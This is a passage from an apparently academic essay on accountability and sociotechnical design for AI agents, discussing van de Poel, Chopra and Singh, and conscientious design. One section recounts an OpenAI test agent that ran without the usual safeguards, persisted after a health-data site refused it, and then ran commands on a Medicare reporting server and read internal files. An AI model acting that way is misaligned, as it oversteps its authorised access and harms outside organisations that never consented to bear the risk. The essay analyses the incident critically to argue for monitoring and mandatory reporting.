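The robots in the story have two advantages that many real systems lack. They can state the exact norm they followed, and their reports are true. Cranefield and Oren recognise part of the problem when they ask what records an agent should keep of its options, reasons and results, how it should shorten them for a human reader, and how to protect other people's privacy when one agent works for several parties. But an agent that leaves out the embarrassing part of its record could mislead the operator, who would then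 change the wrong norm.

The robots are also probably not accountable in the full sense, because nobody punishes them and it is hard to see what punishment would amount to. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it might face a sanction. This works only if its designers have given it something to lose, such as a score that it tries to maximise, and they then decide how severe the sanction is. The questioning in the example is still useful because it reveals the faulty norm. But it resembles debugging more than a trial, and the wounded could not get compensation from a robot.

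### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing its models internally and had asked the agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents that a minister tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia.

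There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names.

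The people affected learned of this slowly:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal, and nobody at OpenAI or Services Australia notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check |
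| 15 September | They confirm the weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have now learned of the breach |
| 24 September | The government makes it public |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that 84 days passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI took about 54 days to discover what its agent had done and another 30 to tell the agency. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He also wanted to know why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised at the end of September and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare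 hack, creates task force* (2026).

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting was currently voluntary. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes his plans for compulsory reporting and a regulator that can impose significant penalties, with a bill to follow in 2027.

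The recommendation is more cautious than the headlines. Under it, the government would "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows such incidents. The government published the 18 recommendations but not the review's findings.

The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics. The article also says that the agent broke no current law. The police statement doesn't establish that, since it only explains why they didn't investigate.

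### What each principle would have required

OpenAI evidently kept usable records, because its security team could reconstruct the breach eight weeks later from a review covering billions of runs. The agent met Dignum's definition of transparency in this respect, but nobody looked at the records in time. To catch the breach sooner, the principle would have had to require monitoring as well as access, for example an alarm when an agent persists after a website has refused it, and a person who checks the alarm within hours. The stated reasoning of current models can help that person, but it may omit or misdescribe what led to an action, so they also need an independent record of what the agent did. Services Australia had neither the model's reasoning nor an independent record, and depended on what OpenAI chose to send.

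The chain of responsibility begins with the agent as the direct cause, and OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" describes that part correctly. The chain also includes the staff who set the task, chose a model without the usual safeguards and let it use live websites, as well as Services Australia, whose server accepted commands from a public page. The agency's failure doesn't reduce OpenAI's share of the responsibility, because securing a portal and containing an agent are separate duties and each organisation could have carried out its own.

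It is harder to judge from outside whether OpenAI should have foreseen the June breach. Its agents' break-in at the software platform Hugging Face came a month later, so it could not have served as a warning. But by August the company knew about that break-in, so it had good reason to treat the Medicare discovery as urgent, and it took another month to report it.

Accountability failed at the first phase of Cranefield and Oren's process, which starts when the accountee notices a bad outcome. Services Australia had the right to demand an account but did not know there was anything to ask about. An obligation to report is therefore necessary wherever only the accountor can notice a bad outcome. The debate eventually took place in parliament and between the government and the company. The judgement has so far produced an apology and plans for new rules, and HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is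 not expected to face consequences.

This outcome fits a distinction by the political scientist Jonathan Fox, which Cranefield and Oren summarise. An institution that only gives access to existing information has "opaque" transparency. If others can also demand explanations, the transparency is "clear" and the institution has soft accountability. Hard accountability requires that somebody can impose sanctions or compensation. Australia moved from no accountability to soft accountability between September and November.

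Singh's approach would have applied a simpler test earlier, which is whether the agent had consent. Services Australia had consented to visitors reading its published statistics, but not to their running commands on its server, and it did not give consent just because the server ran the commands. An agent that treated a refusal of access as a refusal of consent would have stopped at the first website, which belonged to the Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI could also have built its own copy of the websites for the test, so that no outside organisation had to bear the risk of an experiment it did not know about.

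The Australian review suggests considering a new offence of "failure to prevent" for the worst cases. Depending on how the offence is worded, a court might not have to decide whether a machine can be responsible or what the company intended, and could focus on the precautions the company took. The court would then need to know which precautions were reasonable. Cranefield and Oren draw a comparison with a city council that builds storm drains for rain expected once in twenty years. After a once-in-a-century flood, the council can defend itself by showing that its drains met the best practice elsewhere. A developer of autonomous agents would have a much shorter history of practice to cite.

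## From designing an agent to designing a sociotechnical system

A more cautious agent would not have broken into the Medicare portal, but only a redesign of the monitoring and reporting around it could have shortened the twelve weeks before OpenAI told Services Australia. From about 2018, several agent researchers and philosophers argued that designing for values requires designing the whole system, including the people, rules and machines around the agent.

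### Van de Poel's five components

In 2018 a listener asked Van de Poel whether the value hierarchy would work for whole sociotechnical systems. He gave a tentative answer then and published a fuller one in 2020. In his account, a traditional sociotechnical system, such as a railway, consists of technical artefacts, human agents, and institutions, meaning the rules that people follow. An AI system also has artificial agents, which act independently, interact with their surroundings and adapt to them, and technical norms, which are rules in code that regulate those agents.

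Van de Poel separates technical norms, which govern artificial agents, from institutions, which govern people, because the two work differently. Dutch drivers keep to the right because they understand the rule, expect others to follow it, and expect a fine if they break it. A program has no such expectations, and a rule in its code affects it through physical causes. Programmers can translate a law into code, and software can steer people towards some actions, but neither kind of rule directly governs the other kind of agent.

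He also distinguishes people from artificial agents. Designers can build values into an artificial agent, whereas people have values without anyone having designed them. Only people can embed values in something else, since in his view this requires intentions.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

Van de Poel distinguishes between a design's intended, realised and embodied values. The intended value is the one the designers aim for, and the realised value is the one that results from use. A design embodies a value if its proper use promotes that value because designers made it for that purpose. A sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, although its makers intended it to. A bread knife can be used to kill, but it doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

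He needs the notion of embodied values because intended and realised values are poor guides to whether a system complies with an ethical code. Designers with good intentions can still make a bad product. Realised values become known only after release and can depend on misuse or bad luck, so one crash doesn't show that a self-driving car is unsafe.

A system as a whole can fail to support a value that one of its components supports, as in a hypothetical alarm service for elderly people who live alone.

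| Kind of component | In the alarm service |
|---|---|
| Technical artefact | A wrist sensor that registers falls |
| Artificial agent | A program that interprets the signals and calls the nurse on duty, then a second nurse if the first does not respond |
| Technical norm | The program stops calling once a nurse taps "received" |
| Human agents | The clients and the nurses |
| Institution | Nurses must tap "received" within two minutes, or the manager records a failure |

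One night a nurse is with a client when the program reports that another client has fallen. She taps "received", as the rule requires, and intends to go there next, but an emergency keeps her where she is for two hours. The program worked as designed. It detected the fall and called for help at once, so it embodies safety. But the second client still spent two hours on the floor, even though the nurse followed the rule.

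On Van de Poel's account, a system embodies a value if following its rules and technical norms realises that value, thanks to components that people designed for that purpose. The alarm service fails this test. Having the program keep calling other nurses until one scans a tag at the client's door would help, but better fall detection would not.

The verdict would be different if the service had a rule that nurses must go at once and the nurse had ignored it. The service would then embody safety but fail to achieve it in practice, and the manager should first find out why nurses break the rule. Van de Poel recommends changing how people use a system when the design is sound, and changing the design when it isn't. Sometimes designers also have to add a value to their aims because the results reveal one they never considered, such as fair treatment when a system turns out to discriminate.

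Van de Poel's definition is too permissive about rules that nobody can keep. If one nurse covers forty clients, a rule that she must reach each of them at once is worthless, but the service might still count as embodying safety because clients would be safe if she followed it. Van de Poel says that the conditions must be appropriate, and he could answer that one nurse for forty clients is not. The definition then depends heavily on what counts as appropriate, and designers would have to state staffing levels as carefully as the rules.

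Researchers had mostly tried to build ethics into artificial agents, but van de Poel suggests that technical norms may sometimes be a better target because they regulate what the agents do. He also points out that an agent that adapts can lose a value its designers gave it, which he calls "disembodying" the value. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, count this among the reasons value-sensitive design needs modifying for machine learning. Van de Poel proposes that people monitor the realised values and redesign the system continually, and perhaps fix some technical norms so that the system cannot alter them.

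### Ethics in the large

Agent researchers reached a similar position. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, use "ethics in the small" for the decisions of individual agents and "ethics in the large" for the governance of the system in which they act. They illustrate the difference with Jean Valjean, who steals bread in *Les Misérables* to feed his sister's family. Stealing is wrong, and so is letting the family starve. Chopra and Singh blame the society that left him only these choices, and they pass no judgement on Valjean himself.

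They define a system $S$ as ethical at time $t$, from the point of view of a set of values $V$, if and only if the outcomes of $S$ align with $V$ at $t$. Norms matter as a means to such outcomes, but a system can fail to produce them even when everybody obeys the norms.

Chopra and Singh take one of their cases from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mortgage company's algorithm uses no racial criterion but rejects creditworthy black applicants. Chopra and Singh add a regulator, who calls the company to account and finds that it broke no lending norm and was not negligent. The regulator can still treat the outcome as unacceptable, close the gap in the norms, and require lenders to report their outcomes every quarter. The company must then change its algorithm or risk breaking the new norms.

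Governance, in their account, consists of three activities. In design, stakeholders ask whether the norms serve everyone's values and whether anyone has been overlooked. In enactment, they check whether people and organisations followed the norms. In adaptation, they revise the norms based on what has happened. For example, a scheme for driverless cars might have no norm against the manufacturer listening to passengers' conversations and using them to sell advertising. The manufacturer would violate no norm by doing this, but the practice conflicts with passengers' privacy, so stakeholders could revise the norms to prohibit it.

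In a month when no client falls while the nurse is busy, the outcomes are fine, so the alarm service is ethical for that month under Chopra and Singh's definition, but it still fails to embody safety under Van de Poel's. Van de Poel's definition is more useful before launch, when there are no outcomes to examine, while Chopra and Singh's is better for detecting a rule that seems sound as written but fails in practice.

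Their definition also leaves open whose values should count. Two systems can each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's. Chopra and Singh treat a system's norms as its ethics "for all practical purposes", and point out that driving schools teach pupils to keep their hands on the wheel and don't discuss grand dilemmas. Following the norms is good advice for a learner driver, but it is less helpful to someone who thinks the norms themselves are unjust, as the opponents of slavery did. The definition allows such a critic to judge the system from outside, but it gives no reason to prefer her values to the system's.

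### The objection to single-agent ethics

In 2020, Murukannaiah and colleagues criticised their own field on these grounds. They wrote that research on AI ethics concentrated on a robot or car in a hypothetical dilemma, or on one algorithm's biased decisions. They added that even researchers on multiagent systems mostly analysed stakeholders' values to specify a single agent, and cited Friedman, Kahn and Borning on this point. One of the paper's four authors is Catholijn Jonker, Detweiler's supervisor.

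The complaint fits the meal assistant, whose four values all belong to one user, but it is less fair to value-sensitive design itself. The UrbanSim team designed for a whole region of people who disagreed, and by 2017 Friedman's group had included social structure in what a team may design. The focus narrowed when agent researchers borrowed the method and applied it to individual agents, which they knew how to build.

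Murukannaiah and colleagues propose specifying a system in two tiers. The social tier contains the principals (the people and organisations that act in the system), their roles, and the norms between them. The technical tier contains the software agents that act for the principals, and resources such as databases and sensors. Some stakeholders are not principals. For example, when a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and physician make decisions, while the patient generally doesn't but still has an interest in the rules.

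The system as a whole also needs what they call an ethical posture, a principle for dealing with people whose values differ. A utilitarian posture maximises the total satisfaction of all stakeholders. An egalitarian posture minimises the differences between them. Suppose a library is choosing a norm for phones, and scores how well each option satisfies three parties out of ten:

| Norm | Caller | Phone's owner | Other readers | Total | Largest difference |
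|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones may ring for family calls | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 8 |
| Phones may only vibrate | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 1 |

Phones can ring in a library that follows a utilitarian rule but not in one that follows an egalitarian rule. An agent that used only its owner's score, and not the readers', would also let the phone ring. The scores in this example are invented. Murukannaiah and colleagues warn that value preferences cannot in general be treated as expected utilities, the way game theory usually treats them, so a designer who wants to add up the scores must first justify them.

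They doubt that asking people will reveal their preferences. Surveys that ask people directly to rank their values are "likely to be futile", they argue, because answers to hypothetical moral questions have failed to predict how people act in real life. They propose that agents learn instead from what their users do, from whether users approve of the agent's actions, and from sanctions by other people's agents. But the evidence they cite concerns trolley dilemmas, which few people ever face, so it is weak evidence against interviews, such as asking an elderly woman why she dislikes a camera in her living room. Behaviour can mislead as well, since people often accept a website's terms only because they can't negotiate them.

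The paper is a research agenda and has no results. *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) extended that agenda with dilemmas that involve several users, including cases where someone misjudges people's values or where norms conflict. The group also kept the older method, value-sensitive design. *Ethics in MAS* (Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2023), a two-hour tutorial on ethics in multiagent systems, gave it fifteen minutes, as much as any other topic.

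### Conscientious design

Pablo Noriega, Harko Verhagen, Julian Padget and Mark d'Inverno have gone further towards a working procedure, which they call conscientious design. They limit it to "online institutions", platforms on which people and software agents interact under explicit rules. Software checks each action against the rules and ignores anything they don't cover. For example, the Uber app records a pick-up when a driver collects a passenger, and can record a breach if the driver misses the passenger.

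Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, in *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design*, start from value-sensitive design. They combine it with Christopher Alexander's ideas about buildings and towns that people can comfortably inhabit, and with W. Edwards Deming's total quality management, which aims at continual improvement. Their first addition is a set of three categories for sorting values:

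- Thoroughness covers technical quality, such as reliability and security.
- Mindfulness covers effects on people, such as their privacy and the demands on their attention.
- Responsibility covers the system's relations with its owner, its users and the outside world, such as liability and legitimacy.

A team can use the categories to see what it has missed. If all its values concern reliability and security, for example, it has probably not thought enough about the users.

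Their second addition is a pattern with three parts: the world in which people act, the institution that sets the rules, and the technology that carries out those rules. Designers examine the links between the parts by asking whether the institution's records match what happens in the world, whether the code does what the rules specify, and whether the interface lets people act as the rules allow. In the alarm service, the fault lies in the link between the world and the institution, because the rules treated a tap on a screen as if a nurse were taking care of the client when she wasn't.

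The group's most instructive example of a real platform is the online game League of Legends, where players often abuse their temporary teammates. At first, a jury of selected players judged complaints. The company then replaced the jury with automated sanctions, which critics found opaque, and later let players award one another "honour" for good behaviour. Throughout, critics mainly objected that the company alone decides what counts as a transgression.

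### Eleven heuristics and a train ticket

In *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues break the procedure down into eleven heuristics and apply them to Easyrider, an imaginary platform for train tickets. The railway company owns the platform, an engineer builds it, and passengers and travel agencies' software agents use it.

| Stage | Heuristics | In Easyrider |
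|---|---|---|
| Organising the work | 1. Work in repeated rounds. 2. Give all direct stakeholders a say at different phases. 3. Let the assessment of values drive each round. | The company's aims open the first round, and users' values take precedence when the team evaluates the running system |
| Choosing values | 4. Fit the values to the domain, the stakeholder and the part of the design. 5. Start from each stakeholder's ultimate goal, find the values behind it, and check them against the three categories. | The company wants to fill trains and values an adequate return; passengers want to buy tickets and value flexibility |
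| Building values in | 6. Describe typical means and ends for each value. 7. Choose something observable, and ask stakeholders what level would satisfy them. 8. Turn the result into norms, facilities or information. | For flexibility, passengers can buy or return a ticket until five minutes before departure, and stations have ticket machines; late purchases should exceed 10% of sales |
| Assessing values | 9. Convert the observations into degrees of satisfaction. 10. Combine the degrees for all values. 11. If the result is unsatisfactory, go back through the steps. | The company is satisfied if between 60% and 80% of the seats in a carriage are occupied |

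Suppose that after six months the carriages are 75% full, but only 7% of sales are late purchases. The company is satisfied, but the result falls short of the passengers' threshold. Following the eleventh heuristic, the team revisits its earlier decisions. It might install more ticket machines or look for a better sign of flexibility. It might also persuade passengers to lower their threshold to 5%, which would make the result satisfactory without changing anything at the station. Noriega and colleagues allow stakeholders to relax their thresholds to reach agreement, but Van de Poel's warning about respecifying values applies here too.

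The 10% threshold is a doubtful measure of flexibility because it counts how many passengers buy late rather than how many could. A very flexible service would look rigid if its passengers liked to plan ahead, and a month of cancelled trains would make the service look flexible because people would buy at the last minute. The heuristics do lead the team to write the measure down, so a passenger could point out these problems.

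The heuristics are less demanding than value-sensitive design about who takes part. Under the second heuristic, only direct stakeholders have a say, and here they include the owner and the engineer. The people of the cities that the trains serve are indirect stakeholders, so they have no say. The owner also "has the last word". That may be realistic, since the railway company pays for the platform, but League of Legends players objected to this arrangement. Noriega and colleagues describe the heuristics as work in progress and Easyrider as a toy example.

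### The argument and its difficulties

These proposals share an argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a value is realised depends on what people, rules and machines do together.
2. Some failures happen although every artificial agent behaves as its designers intended, so better agents alone would not prevent them.
3. Designers, or people they can reach, are able to change some of the rules and roles as well as the software.
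4. Anyone who designs for a value should change whatever will do most to realise it.
5. Designing an agent for a value is therefore partly a matter of designing the system around it.

The alarm service supports the second premise. The mortgage company is a weaker case, because it could have repaired its algorithm but had no rule that made it look for the problem.

A team can think broadly about a sociotechnical system and still test a small part of it. Noriega and colleagues require an observable feature and a threshold for each value, and Chopra and Singh's definition requires a stated set of values and a time. The managers of the alarm service could change the one rule about tapping "received" and measure how long clients wait. Without such limits, a team could explain away any failed test, because how long a client lies on the floor also depends on the nurses, their pay, the health budget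 and the last election. The managers would still have to decide where the system ends, and their results would not include anyone outside that boundary.

The third premise is the most vulnerable, because designers seldom control institutions. Van de Poel observes that most sociotechnical systems grow out of older ones and that nobody designs them in full. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, he adds that AI systems are harder to control than traditional ones because they learn and evolve. He answers that redesigning some components may be enough. Engineers can often change a technical norm, but they cannot change a staffing budget or a lending law. In Chopra and Singh's mortgage case, the regulator changes the norms and the programmers then adjust. The argument is therefore addressed to managers and regulators at least as much as to agent researchers, and a researcher who accepts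 it may find that someone else has to make the most useful change.

Participation takes time and money, it favours people who are easy to reach, and an owner can listen to participants and still change nothing. The best safeguard is to give participants power over something specific, such as the threshold at which a value counts as satisfied or the decision to release a new version. Another safeguard is a right of appeal. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, ask whether people can appeal independently against a decision based on an algorithm's advice. Appeals can cost less than consulting everyone beforehand and are open to people nobody thought to invite, but they come too late for anyone the decision has already harmed beyond repair.

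Finally, as Murukannaiah and colleagues accept, good governance doesn't guarantee good agents. An agent may misapply an ethical instruction, correctly carry out an unethical one, or break a norm. If a robot gives a patient a fatal dose, revising the norms afterwards will not save that patient. The conclusion has to keep the word "partly", because designers still need to restrict what the agent can do and test how it behaves. In an online institution, software can stop a forbidden action from taking effect whatever the agent was trying to do, but only within the platform. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was working on the open web, where no single institution mediated its actions.

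### Agents built on language models

Badly behaved agents are a harder problem when they are built on large language models, because nobody can read their rules from their code. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) compares such agents with thirty years of research on multiagent systems and finds that most developers treat agency as a property of a single program. The paper compares ten concepts and judges that, in the new agents, norms, institutions and roles are "not modeled", trust and negotiation are absent, and communication is improvised in ordinary language.

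Their examples are everyday ones. Someone wants to avoid a visitor and has his agent ask the host's agent whether it has the visitor's arrival time. It doesn't, so it asks the visitor and mentions who wants to know. Older agent languages distinguished a request to look something up from a request to find it out, so a designer could have prevented the embarrassment. In another example, an agent that can't get an appointment with one person makes one with somebody else who is free.

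Dignum and Dignum suggest starting from a traditional agent with explicit goals and using a language model for particular parts of the work. The model would handle the practical details of an action, and the agent would check that the result was as expected. They also recommend designing the environment. In a delivery network, for instance, trucks can bid for each parcel, and the truck with the lowest cost wins. The auction works even if the trucks differ in type and intelligence, and the operator can add or remove trucks without redesigning the others.

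Their case for explicit norms is weaker than their case for auctions. They argue that language models learn norms badly because norms are revealed by violations, which are rare and varied, as when a man speeds to get his partner to hospital before she gives birth. But rare and varied exceptions are also hard for a programmer to list in advance, and a model's training data may include many accounts of such drives. They also judge that language-model agents coordinate only shallowly, which describes the systems of late 2025 and may soon be out of date. The lack of institutions is a more lasting problem, because agents that coordinate better can also break rules together more effectively.

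*Institutional AI* (2026) draws on the same tradition and holds that effective coordination requires institutional structures that operate independently of the agents' internal workings. It cites two older tools for electronic institutions, ISLANDER and AMELI. Designers use ISLANDER to specify roles, rules and the permitted sequence of messages. AMELI then runs the institution, passing messages between the agents and sanctioning violations. Such a layer is attractive for language models because it doesn't depend on understanding the agents. But as on Uber or Easyrider, it can govern only the actions that pass through it, and somebody has to write its rules. Dignum and Dignum raise the question of who defines the norms and whose objectives the system serves, but leave it for future research.

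Evidence from practice is thin. Dignum and Dignum wrote a position paper without an experiment, and Chopra and Singh, Murukannaiah and colleagues, and Noriega and colleagues do not report a field study with measured results. A modest field study would be feasible. An alarm service could run the same program in two districts, with a tap ending the calls in one and a scan at the client's door required in the other, and compare how long people wait on the floor for help.
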